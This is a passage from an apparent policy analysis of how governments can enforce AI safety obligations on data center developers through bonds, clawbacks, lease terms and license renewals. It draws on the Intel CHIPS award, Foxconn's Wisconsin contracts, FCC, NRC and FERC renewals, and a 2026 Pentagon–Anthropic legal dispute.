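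The announcement overstated how much had changed. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 describes the amended award, which dropped the milestones and most other restrictions but kept the limits on foreign expansion, on joint research with certain foreign entities and on how Intel uses the money. Commerce may still be able to recover some or all of the award if Intel breaks these limits. They come largely from the act itself, and the department could not negotiate away the act's requirements.

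Congress had also required recovery for delays, but Commerce and Intel got around that by redefining completion. A clawback for delay gives little protection if the agency can do this. Under the amended award, each project counts as complete once Intel has spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Commerce found that Intel had already done so, and according to GAO, Intel no longer has to report progress on the dropped milestones.

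The government's stake rose in value from $8.9 billion at the time of the deal to about $44.6 billion in July 2026. But the government has no board seat or right to inside information, and it must usually vote as Intel's board recommends, so the shares don't replace the reports it gave up. They also give the government a reason to be lenient with Intel, because a penalty that reduced the company's market value by $10 billion would cost the government about $1 billion as a shareholder.

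A government could adapt one term of the Intel deal to enforce safety obligations. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the July 2026 price of $102.99, that right would be worth about $20 billion, before allowing for the effect of the new shares on the price. A similar right against an AI developer would let a government penalize a breach by buying shares at a discount, without closing a data center or suing for damages. However, a refusal to cooperate with testers is harder to prove than the sale of a majority stake.

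Other companies also got new terms. Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. One company postponed two projects, along with their due dates and clawback dates, by two years, and told GAO that it wanted to add another project that it could open sooner. That change may have been sensible, but an agency that moves a clawback date before it arrives does not have to decide whether to enforce it.

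### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017, Foxconn promised to build a huge display screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?* (Cushman, 2021) compares the original contract with its replacement. The new contract has a six-year term, according to *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion* (Office of Gov. Evers).

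| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Maximum credits per job | about $219,000 | about $55,000 |
| Length | 15 years | 6 years |

The state had agreed to pay Foxconn only after it hired workers and invested money, and an independent accountant had to certify the figures. When Foxconn hired too few people, WEDC refused to pay. Officials also told the company that the smaller plant it was now building did not qualify, according to WPR's *WEDC Says Foxconn Not Eligible For State Tax Credits Under Current Contract*. The state therefore had no tax credits to recover under the first contract.

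The clawback would have protected the state much less. Missing the job targets before 2023 would not have put Foxconn in default. By the end of 2023 the company could have earned about $1.37 billion in credits, but the state could have recovered at most $500 million if employment then fell too low. By 2032 Foxconn could have earned the full $2.85 billion, and the limit on recovery would have dropped to $250 million, or 9% of the total.

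The smaller project has mostly gone to plan. WEDC verified that by the end of 2024 Foxconn had invested nearly $717 million, created 1,242 jobs and earned $62.9 million in credits. State law required auditors to review WEDC's checks every year for five years, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. In late 2025 WEDC approved up to $16 million more for an expansion (RCEDC, *Foxconn Announces $569 Million Expansion in Racine County*, 2025).

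Mount Pleasant was in a weaker position than the state because the village and Racine County had borrowed heavily to prepare the site. Fortune (2022) reported that even the project's supporters agreed the village had more at stake than the state or Foxconn. The local governments could not withhold money they had already spent, so they asked for security. According to Racine County, Foxconn paid $60 million in advance, gave them a first claim on land it owned in the area, and provided an affiliate's guarantee that began at $135 million. The state also backed 40% of the local debt (Village of Mount Pleasant, *Development Fact Sheet*).

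Foxconn also guaranteed that its site would have a taxable value of at least $1.4 billion from 2023 to 2047. If the value falls short, Foxconn must pay the missing property tax, regardless of what it has built. These agreed damages have worked so far, with Foxconn paying $14.3 million for 2023 and $15 million for 2024 (Conquest-Ware, 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*). The village doesn't have to prove harm, because an assessor values the site and a formula sets the payment. The village also has a strong reason to collect, because it needs the money to repay its debts.

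Microsoft is now building a $4 billion data center campus on much of the land. An agency that supplies land or a power line to such a campus before it opens is in Mount Pleasant's position and will need similar security.

### State tax exemptions for data centers

A sales tax exemption can work as a staged payment, if the state can end it after a breach, or as a clawback, if the state can recover the tax it has already given up. Neither would be enough to enforce an expensive safety obligation. In the earlier example, an exemption on $3 billion of replacement chips saved the developer $180 million. If the developer replaces its chips every four years, complying costs $800 million for every $180 million saved. It would rather lose the exemption than comply, even if the state caught every breach.

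There is little public evidence on how often states attach clawbacks to data center exemptions, and even less on how often they enforce them. But concern for the state budget does not explain leniency well. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*, which argues for repealing such tax breaks, reports that the few states that have measured their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents per dollar of exemption. A state losing that much could save money by ending the exemption, though its officials might still worry about losing a prominent employer.

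The AI Now Institute wants clawbacks of federal support to be automatic, proportional to the breach, and based on independent data rather than companies' own statements. Officials could check job claims against payroll records, for example. Proportionality is harder to apply to a safety obligation, because the contract has to specify how much of the benefit depends on testing. Otherwise, a developer that meets its investment and job targets but turns away testers will argue that it has kept most of its promises and should repay very little.

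### How large a bond has to be

To deter a breach, the bond B has to satisfy the enforcement condition in place of the developer's loss L:

B ≥ c / (d × q)

Here c is again the cost of complying, d the chance of detection and q the chance that the agency acts on a detected breach. With a compliance cost of $200 million a year, the smallest bond that works is:

| Chance of detection | Agency always claims | Agency claims 60% of the time | Agency claims 20% of the time |
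|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $250 million | $417 million | $1.25 billion |
| 50% | $400 million | $667 million | $2 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $5 billion |

The $1 billion bond in the earlier example was therefore larger than necessary, which left a margin in case the agency was less strict than expected.

The developer also has to replace the bond after losing it. Over a 25-year lease, a developer that never complied would save $5 billion, so if it could lose the $667 million bond only once, it would gain by forfeiting it and continuing not to comply. The lease should therefore set a short deadline for lodging a new bond and treat a missed deadline as a default. An agency can prove that a deposit is missing much more easily than it can prove that a developer hasn't cooperated with testers.

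The cost of posting a bond depends on its form. If the developer deposits $667 million in cash, raises the money at 10% a year and earns 4% on the deposit, the bond costs it about $40 million a year. A bank guarantee for the same sum, at an illustrative fee of 1.5% a year, would cost about $10 million a year, though the bank may also want collateral, which would raise the cost. A large developer could afford either form, since 100,000 chips cost about $1.1 billion a year at IFP's early-2025 prices. A young company with poor credit might have to deposit the whole sum in cash, so bonds favor established developers.

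A developer that intends to comply can lower this cost by accepting more inspection. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% cuts the necessary bond from $667 million to $417 million, which saves about $15 million a year if the developer posts the bond in cash.

The wording of the bond affects how quickly the agency gets paid. Under an on-demand guarantee, the bank pays when the agency presents a document stating that a breach has occurred, and any dispute comes later. An insurer that issues a conventional surety bond can first investigate whether the developer defaulted, which may bring back the delay and litigation of a clawback. Developers will fear that an agency might make a false claim under an on-demand guarantee to extract other concessions. An independent expert could certify the breach before the bank pays, which would protect the developer but delay payment of genuine claims.

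### When a penalty becomes a price

A common objection to fixed penalties is that companies come to treat them as the price of doing what they want. This is acceptable for Mount Pleasant, which needed the tax revenue to repay its debts. When Foxconn makes up the missing tax, the village's spokesman says the company is "satisfying the financial commitments" it made, and he is right. But a government that wanted to know whether a model could help attack a power grid still doesn't know after the developer has paid a penalty.

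A fixed penalty is also most likely to fail when the obligation matters most, because the most capable models are likely to earn the most, which gives the developer the strongest reason to release the model and accept the penalty. Suppose testing a new model would delay its release by a month and cost the developer $900 million in sales lost to a rival. A $667 million bond with an expected loss of $200 million would not stop the developer from skipping the test.

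Penalties can escalate, but a schedule that starts low may take years to have any effect. Suppose the first penalty is $200 million, the second $600 million and the third $1.8 billion. The agency detects half of all breaches and penalizes 60% of those, so a developer in breach has a 30% chance of a penalty each year. Its expected loss is $60 million a year at first, $180 million after one penalty and $540 million after two. A developer that saves $200 million a year by not complying would comply only after paying two penalties, which would take nearly seven years on average.

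A better design starts with a penalty that deters the first breach and adds a daily charge while the breach continues. A charge of $3 million a day would reach about $270 million after three months and $1.1 billion after a year. The daily charge makes it expensive for the developer to hold out and negotiate, the tactic Ayres and Braithwaite described. Without the initial penalty, the developer could wait to be caught before complying, as it could with a power cutoff.

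Contract law limits such schedules, because American courts generally enforce agreed damages that reasonably estimate the likely loss but not sums that mainly punish. Mount Pleasant's formula is easy to defend because it follows the property tax the village would otherwise have collected. Nobody can estimate the loss from a missed model test with much confidence, so a developer could argue that a $667 million forfeit is a punishment. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the penalties in a statute. An agency could also pay the developer for each year of compliance, since courts are less likely to see the loss of an unearned payment as a penalty.

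### Putting a value on land and power

A government that has paid $600 million in cash knows how much to claw back. In exchange for security, however, IFP proposed mainly faster permits and easier access to energy, and a developer cannot return the time it has saved. The contract therefore has to put a dollar value on these benefits before the government can claw them back.

Clawing back only the discounts on land and power would recover too little. A lessee that pays fair market rent has received no land discount and so has nothing to repay. A power discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour is easy to measure, but it would save a data center with 100,000 H100 chips only about $6 million a year.

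The time saved is worth far more. If federal help let a 100-megawatt data center open a year earlier, the $550 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a year's delay would be a reasonable starting point for the clawback. The parties would have to agree on the amount at signing, because the developer could later claim that it would have gotten the permits just as quickly without help.

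They would also have to decide whether the sum falls over time. Wisconsin's clawback limits did, which makes some sense for jobs because the state has already benefited from the years of employment. But a developer's early cooperation with testers does little to reduce the danger from a more capable model it trains ten years later, so the amount at risk for a safety obligation should stay level or rise.

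## Whether governments would use these powers, and for what

Every penalty in the enforcement condition depends on q, the chance that the government acts on a breach it has detected. No government is known to have enforced a safety obligation attached to an AI data center, so evidence about q has to come from other industries. The most similar are industries where a company builds something expensive and must later ask a regulator to renew its permission to run it.

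### Renewals in broadcasting, nuclear power and hydropower

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations. Two studies in the *Journal of Broadcasting* counted 78 stations that lost their licenses between 1934 and 1969, through revocation or refused renewal, and 64 between 1970 and 1978. Licenses lasted three years in the 1970s and there were about 8,500 stations on average, so the FCC must have granted roughly 25,000 renewals from 1970 to 1978, or about 400 for every license lost.

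Congress has since made it harder to refuse renewals. Licenses now last up to eight years, and since 1996 rivals have been unable to compete for a station's frequency at renewal. The FCC must renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It can also renew for a shorter term, a much milder penalty than closing the station.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors for 40 years and can extend a license by up to 20 years at a time. By the end of 2024 it had granted first renewals to 96 reactors and refused none, but some owners gave up on renewal. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was meant to be a test case for renewal, but its owner closed it for good in 1992, after questions about whether its pressure vessel had become brittle. The owner of Crystal River in Florida withdrew its application after the reactor's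 containment building cracked.

New York State helped close the Indian Point nuclear plant, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was willing to keep open. The state refused a water-quality certificate that the reactors needed. Their owner, which was also losing money because natural gas was cheap, agreed in 2017 to shut them down. The commission renewed the licenses in 2018, and the last reactor closed in 2021.

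FERC seldom refuses to renew a hydropower license but often changes its terms. New licenses commonly require owners to leave more water in the river, build passages for fish and let the public use the banks. If federal wildlife agencies require fish passages, FERC must include them in the license. On the Klamath River in Oregon and California, this requirement made four dams so expensive to keep that their owner, PacifiCorp, agreed to give them up. Demolition crews removed the last of them in 2024.

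In November 1997, FERC refused outright to renew the license of the Edwards Dam on the Kennebec River in Maine and ordered the dam's removal. It had never before ordered a dam removed against the owner's wishes. The dam had blocked migrating fish since 1837, and FERC found that fish passages would cost more than removal. The dam supplied less than 0.1% of Maine's electricity, so the public lost almost nothing when FERC used its strongest power. The owner settled in 1998 and gave the dam to the state, while a shipyard and the owners of dams upstream paid most of the cost of removal. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether FERC had the power to order the removal.

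In all three industries, an old license generally remains in force while the regulator considers a timely application to renew it. PacifiCorp's main Klamath license expired in 2006, and the company ran the dams on annual extensions under the old terms for more than a decade. A regulator that avoids a decision therefore keeps the old terms in place. A data center lease with the same rule would let a developer keep its site for years without meeting any new safety obligation.

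### Why rare refusals are hard to interpret

Rare refusals, like the Australian regulators' rare use of their strongest powers, may mean that an agency is timid or that companies comply out of fear. Suppose an agency refuses two of 1,000 renewals, or 0.2%. It punished 1% of the companies that broke their promises if there were 200 of them, but half if there were only four.

Random inspections could distinguish the two, because they would show how many companies were in breach whether or not the agency had acted. Researchers could follow each breach to see whether it led to a fine, a shorter license, a withdrawn application or nothing. They could also compare compliance in the year before a renewal with the year after, because a company that takes the threat seriously has more reason to comply as the decision approaches.

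A change in the rules can also show whether a threat was working. Until 1987, the FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and broadcast opposing views. The FCC almost never revoked a license for violating it. Yet the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk programs grew quickly on AM radio after the FCC dropped the doctrine, which suggests that stations had been avoiding controversy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because music was moving to FM at the time and satellites had made national talk shows cheaper.

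The nuclear record supports both interpretations. Owners spent heavily on aging equipment and withdrew doubtful applications, as they would if they expected a serious review. But in 2007 the NRC's inspector general found that staff reports often did not show how reviewers had independently checked the owners' claims. Some passages closely matched the owners' applications.

An agency that leases land to data centers could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing how many model tests it requested, how many the developer refused or delayed, and what the agency did each time.

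### Why officials might hesitate over AI

Military reliance on AI models is one reason to expect leniency. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. In an April 2026 order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court referred to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". During a war, officials would be reluctant to close a data center that ran such a model.

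Civilian agencies have been less dependent on Anthropic. In August 2025 the company agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government. When President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, several blocked them within days. Agencies needed Anthropic more once it had Mythos, a model that rivals could not match. By April, according to news reports cited in the court order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

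An official who refused the next phase of a campus might put thousands of construction workers out of work, while closing the completed buildings would eliminate far fewer jobs. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said that three new Stargate sites and an expansion near Abilene, Texas, would create more than 25,000 jobs on site. By contrast, El Paso's agreement set a target of only 50 jobs. The construction jobs make it harder for officials to use later phases as leverage, although no local budget depends on those phases yet.

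Rivalry with China can make officials more or less willing to act, depending on the obligation. The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where models do not fully behave as intended. Officials who accept this will dislike a test that delays an American model. But they have good reason to enforce a duty to guard model weights, because the United States would lose its lead if China stole them.

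An official who penalized a data center project would also embarrass any superior who had promoted it. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and promised emergency declarations to help build it. The White House has also tied its Ratepayer Protection Pledge to the Paducah campus. Such projects may lose their political protection after an election, and a new administration may even want its predecessor's projects to fail, as happened with offshore wind.

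However, the government has not always hesitated. The Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic's models produced security commitments within 18 days. The department was acting on a danger it considered urgent and could lift the controls as soon as the company agreed. A missed test at a data center that has run safely for years would seem much less urgent.

### Threats for other purposes

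A government power strong enough to enforce safety obligations can also be used for other purposes. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr mentioned broadcasters' licenses and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day, before the FCC had taken any formal step. After a public outcry, ABC brought the show back within a week of suspending it.

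Carr's threat was not the only pressure on the network, because two large owners of ABC stations had also said they would stop showing the program. One of them, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a merger. Still, a regulator that had hardly ever refused to renew a license appears to have influenced what a network broadcast, and an official count of refusals would not include this case.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

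The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 involved a much larger penalty. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and excluding it from military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

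Anthropic publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The following week, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could change its models' behavior in the middle of an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust and the prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic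 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. It said it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation, and had also offered to help the military switch suppliers. In the company's view, the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and the designation was a punishment for criticizing the government.

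Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, largely agreed with Anthropic on August 27. She set aside one of the two designations, blocked the order to federal agencies and rejected the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, which repeatedly mentioned Anthropic's statements to the press. Hegseth's department was still negotiating the day after the designation was signed, and Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

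A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that no bad motive was necessary. It accepted that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so shapes what the military can do with it. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

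Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The split leaves Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's systems, including through contractors, while other agencies may use its models. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on September 3 that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court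 has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Each side described the other as capable of hold-up. The Pentagon feared that a supplier it depended on might withdraw at a critical moment, and Hegseth said that troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. Anthropic faced losing the business it had built with the government and its contractors unless it gave up two restrictions. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

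The government acted despite its dependence on Claude, partly because the six-month transition let the military keep using the model while it moved to other suppliers. Like the host government in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the Pentagon wanted something for itself, whereas a model test benefits the public at large. Officials may therefore be more willing to use a strong power for their own agency's aims than for the safety obligation that justified it.

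### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not offer a benefit on the condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a state college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly disagreed with its governing board. The Supreme Court held that the teacher could bring a free-speech claim even though he had no right to the job.

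In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that offered money for fighting AIDS only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition for the American groups that had sued, holding that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the program.

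Within this boundary, a lease can require security for models at the site but can't forbid the developer to criticize the administration. Reporting requirements and limits on what a model may produce are harder cases, because they can compel or restrict speech. An agency could defend them more easily if they applied only to models on the leased land and addressed a danger it could identify.

The protection also covers companies that sell to the government, although courts normally balance a contractor's speech against the government's needs as a customer. Lin held that this balancing did not apply to Anthropic, because banning contractors from all business with the company went far beyond ending a contract, and added that Anthropic would have won under the balancing test too. But the doctrine protects constitutional rights, not profits, so neither test would help a developer much against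 a demand for cheap computing or for shares like the government's stake in Intel.

### What the fear of hold-up costs

Investors need not expect an outright seizure, which became rare after the late 1970s, to worry about misuse. Take the developer that has lodged a $1 billion bond, saves $200 million a year by not complying, and has a 30% chance of losing the bond in any year it breaks its promise. Now suppose there is also a chance m each year that the government will take the bond for an unrelated reason, whether or not the developer has complied. If the government can take the bond only once a year, breaking the promise adds an expected loss of:

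(1 − m) × 0.3 × $1 billion

If m is 10%, the added loss is $270 million and the developer still complies. At 40%, the added loss falls to $180 million and the developer does better by breaking the promise, as it does in this example whenever m exceeds one-third. Misuse therefore weakens the safety obligation as well as harming the developer.

Even at 10%, a developer that always complied would expect to lose $100 million a year. If it had spent $4.5 billion on 100,000 chips, it would need an annual return about 2.2 percentage points higher to offset that expected loss. Like a mining company that expects hold-up, it might build less, go elsewhere or insist on better terms. It might also refuse the safety obligation if signing would give officials another pretext to penalize it.

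The Anthropic dispute made other companies aware of this risk. More than a hundred of the company's business customers told it they were concerned about the government's actions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. These accounts come from parties opposed to the designation, and nobody has yet measured an effect on investment in data centers.

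### Safeguards against weak and abusive enforcement

**Triggers written in advance.** Officials are more likely to act if the lease lists exactly what counts as a breach. If the deadline for admitting testers is 30 days, as in the invented lease clause, an official only has to check the dates before claiming part of the bond. The list also limits misuse if the agency cannot impose the penalty for anything else. Vague wording would remove much of this protection, as it did when the appeals court accepted that "manipulate" could cover a company's openly stated restrictions.

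Michael both negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and wrote the memo that called the company a risk. An independent assessor, with no part in the negotiations, would make it harder for officials to invent a breach. The assessor would also make officials more likely to act on findings if the lease required the agency to respond publicly to each one within a set time. But an assessor paid by the developer may be lenient, and one whom an official can dismiss may do what the official wants. The parties could agree on a list of qualified assessors at signing, draw one at random for a fixed term, and pay the fee from a deposit.

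Ayres and Braithwaite recommended graduated penalties to make agencies more willing to act. Such penalties can also limit misuse if the agency must try the smaller ones first. The law behind each of the Anthropic designations seemed to provide a similar safeguard, because it required the defense secretary to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered, but the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid delay and expense. A lease would therefore need a fixed order of penalties, with a narrow exception for emergencies. But an official who would never dare to end a lease might readily use a series of small fines to harass a developer.

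**Automatic expiry.** A benefit could end on a fixed date unless the assessor certified that the developer had complied. This mainly raises the chance that a detected breach is penalized, because a reluctant official could no longer protect the developer by doing nothing. Suppose the official acts after 20% of detected breaches. If the official must act to impose a penalty, the developer pays it in those 20% of cases. If the benefit expires unless the official grants a waiver, the developer loses it in the other 80%. With a penalty or benefit worth $1 billion and an even chance of detection, the expected loss from a breach rises from $100 million to $400 million.

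The true increase would probably be smaller, because a determined official could grant more waivers or redefine compliance, as Commerce redefined completion for Intel. Expiry also creates a new risk that someone could extract a concession by delaying the certificate. The benefit should therefore continue if the assessor misses a deadline through no fault of the developer, and only a finding of noncompliance should end it.

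The Defense Department's cybersecurity program already uses certificates that expire. Contractors that handle certain sensitive information must obtain a three-year certificate from an outside assessor, and a senior company official must affirm compliance every year. The government should set expiry dates on benefits it would be willing to let lapse, such as a tax exemption or permission to install more chips, so that officials aren't forced to grant a waiver to keep a vital data center open.

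Giving penalties an end date would also limit misuse, because an agency that wanted to extend one would have to show that the breach was continuing. Ordinary bans on federal contractors generally last no more than three years, but the designation of Anthropic had no end date.

**A right of appeal** limits misuse but can make officials less willing to act, because they will have to defend their decision. It also does little for a company that has already been harmed. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, which remained in force for more than six months before the court ruled. That court also held that Anthropic could no longer complain about the lack of advance notice, because it had since been given a chance to respond and had failed to persuade the Pentagon.

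A lease could avoid both problems by requiring the agency to give notice and an arbitrator to hold a quick hearing before any large penalty takes effect. In an emergency, the agency could act first and defend its decision within ten days. The daily charge for a continuing breach would accumulate during appeals, to keep the developer from using them to gain time, but the developer would pay it only if it lost.

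These safeguards would bind the agency that signed the lease, but not the rest of the government. When Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under one law, its designation under the other law still stood. Similarly, an agency that could not end a developer's lease for a political reason might ask another department to restrict the developer's exports or exclude it from contracts. The developer could negotiate a promise of compensation for such measures and might be able to enforce it in court under *Winstar*. But the promise would have to be explicit, and an agency that leases land may have no authority to make it for other agencies.
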